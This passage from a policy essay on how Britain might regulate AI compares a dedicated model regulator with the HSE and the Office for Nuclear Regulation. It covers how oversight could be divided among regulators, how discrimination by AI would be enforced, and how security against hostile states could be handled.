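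He compares this with cars, where the law covers both how people drive and whether the manufacturer fits seatbelts. Ritchie and colleagues point out that medicines are regulated in a similar way. A company must show that a drug is safe enough to sell, a doctor must prescribe it sensibly, and the patient may not sell it on. Critics who say that Britain should regulate uses rather than technology therefore have to explain why AI should be regulated differently from most other dangerous products.

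A single standard for models could also be too restrictive for some users. A standard strict enough for the general public could make a model useless to a hospital laboratory that studies infections. The regulator would have to let developers offer such users wider access, and the health regulators would be better at checking which laboratories should have it.

Two parliamentary committees have also recommended new bodies, but with different jobs. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is mostly concerned with advanced models and what developers do with them. The human rights committee's proposed body would take complaints about AI of any kind, issue binding codes for the whole supply chain and look for patterns of incidents across the economy. It would be much more likely to interfere with the work of the CQC or the HSE.

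Such a body would be good at spotting the fault in the Bristol assistant, because it could compare the hospital's report with the plant's. It would only need to receive the reports, not take over inspecting hospitals.

### Dividing the work

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ritchie wants rules on models in addition to rules on use, and his proposal would leave the CQC regulating hospitals and the HSE regulating chemical plants. Lord Harper's objection to an all-purpose AI regulator is much weaker against a small one that deals only with developers. They still disagree about whether developers need a regulator at all. Ritchie has the better argument here, because no existing regulator can do the job.

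A combined system could borrow from the HSE's arrangements. One Act would set common duties, as the 1974 Act does for factories and railways. A regulator for AI models would enforce the developer's duties, and the existing regulators would enforce everyone else's. The supplier would answer to the regulator of the industry it sold to, and would have a legal right to the information it needed from the developer.

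The gap at Stafford Hospital suggests two further rules. If a regulator traced an accident to a fault in the model, it should be able to refer the fault to the model regulator, which would have to investigate or explain in writing why it would not. If two regulators each thought the other was responsible, the law should specify which of them had to act until that was settled. The model regulator would be the sensible choice where the fault might also exist in other products.

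This system would still produce disputes. For example, the model regulator and a supplier trying to satisfy the CQC might make conflicting demands of the developer. The system would also need a shared pool of specialists, since most sector regulators could not afford their own. But the alternatives are a single body that knows too little about chemical plants, or many bodies with no power over the company that trained the model.

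### Is the HSE really a precedent?

The HSE deals with a very large number of companies whose hazards are mostly familiar, while a regulator of AI models would deal with a handful of companies whose hazards nobody fully understands. Supporters of a model regulator can point to the HSE as proof that one British body can police danger across the economy, but these differences make the comparison weaker than it looks.

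The HSE learns by comparing companies. After visiting 1,000 worktop workshops, its inspectors will know which ones control the dust well, and they can expect the rest to do the same. A regulator with only four AI developers to inspect has little to compare. If all four use a similar test and the test is poor, it may become accepted good practice because nobody has tried anything else.

One advantage of having few companies to regulate is closer supervision. The HSE can visit only a small share of workplaces in any year, but a regulator of AI models with 60 technical staff could assign 15 to each of four developers. They could read internal test results and notice when a safety team lost an argument. But they might become too close to the people they were checking. Unlike an HSE inspector, who may never again meet a joiner he has annoyed, they would see the same managers every week and might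 hope to work for them one day.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation is a closer match for an AI regulator than the HSE is. It regulates a few powerful companies, assigns inspectors to particular sites, and tries to prevent rare accidents. But physicists understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model, and AI models, unlike reactors, can be downloaded. A five-year assessment would also be far too slow for AI.

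The HSE is a better precedent for the companies that use AI. Hundreds of thousands of companies will do so, and most will never meet an inspector. They will need a common duty, with guidance for their own trade. The HSE and local councils already do much of this work for safety, and Parliament does not need to create a new body to repeat it.

### Discrimination

Safety law lets a company consider cost when deciding which precautions are reasonably practicable, but equality law is stricter about some kinds of unfairness. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can't defend the decision by proving that fair treatment would have been expensive. If a rule applies to everyone but puts women at a disadvantage, the employer may be able to justify it, but not solely on the grounds that it saves money. A regulator trained to ask what is reasonably practicable would therefore often start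 with the wrong question in discrimination cases.

The regulator would also need different evidence. An inspector can see that a saw is unguarded, but to tell whether hiring software is biased, she has to compare many applications. If the software shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the gap deserves investigation, but it might have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in relevant qualifications. Any bias may come from the model, the employer's old hiring records or the way the supplier combined them.

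Ritchie and colleagues would update existing equality law instead of writing separate rules for AI. They warn that software can discriminate through characteristics associated with ethnicity or disability, even if it isn't given a person's ethnicity. This makes intent hard to prove, and it is often unclear whether the developer or the user is responsible.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission would be a more natural enforcer against discrimination by AI than a safety regulator, but it would need the results of tests that only the developer can run. The regulator of AI models could require developers to run these tests and share the results with the Commission. This would add modestly to the regulator's work without making a body set up to prevent catastrophes rule on every unfair job rejection.

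Copying the HSE would cause another problem where the state uses AI, for example to profile prisoners. The 1974 Act applies to government departments, but the HSE cannot prosecute them and can only issue a formal censure. An AI law with the same exemption would be weakest in government, where some of the human rights committee's worst examples occur.

### Hostile states

The HSE mostly deals with companies that are careless, ignorant or short of money, and rarely with anyone who is trying to cause an accident. An AI model is a target for foreign intelligence services, which will ignore a prohibition notice. They might steal the model, tamper with its training or use it to attack British power stations.

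A regulator can still make developers harder to steal from, but it is difficult to say how secure they should be. A company cannot defend itself against every method available to a foreign government, and nobody can calculate the chance that one will try. In the nuclear industry, the government gives companies a secret description of the attackers they must be able to resist, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges whether each site's security is good enough. An AI regulator could do the same for the theft of models, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. Developers would then know what standard to meet without having to guess what spies might do.

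The need for secrecy would make a regulator of AI models work differently from the HSE. When the HSE learns of a faulty switch, it can warn every company that uses one. If an AI regulator published a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards, it would help attackers before developers could respond, so it would need to warn developers privately before telling the public. Some of its staff and board members would need security clearance, which could make it harder to include the outside members that an AI board should have.

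The regulator also could do little about a model that a hostile state had built or released for anyone to download. It could tell British hospitals and chemical plants not to use the model, or at least to keep it away from anything important. Stopping the state from using the model against them would be a job for the police, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces.
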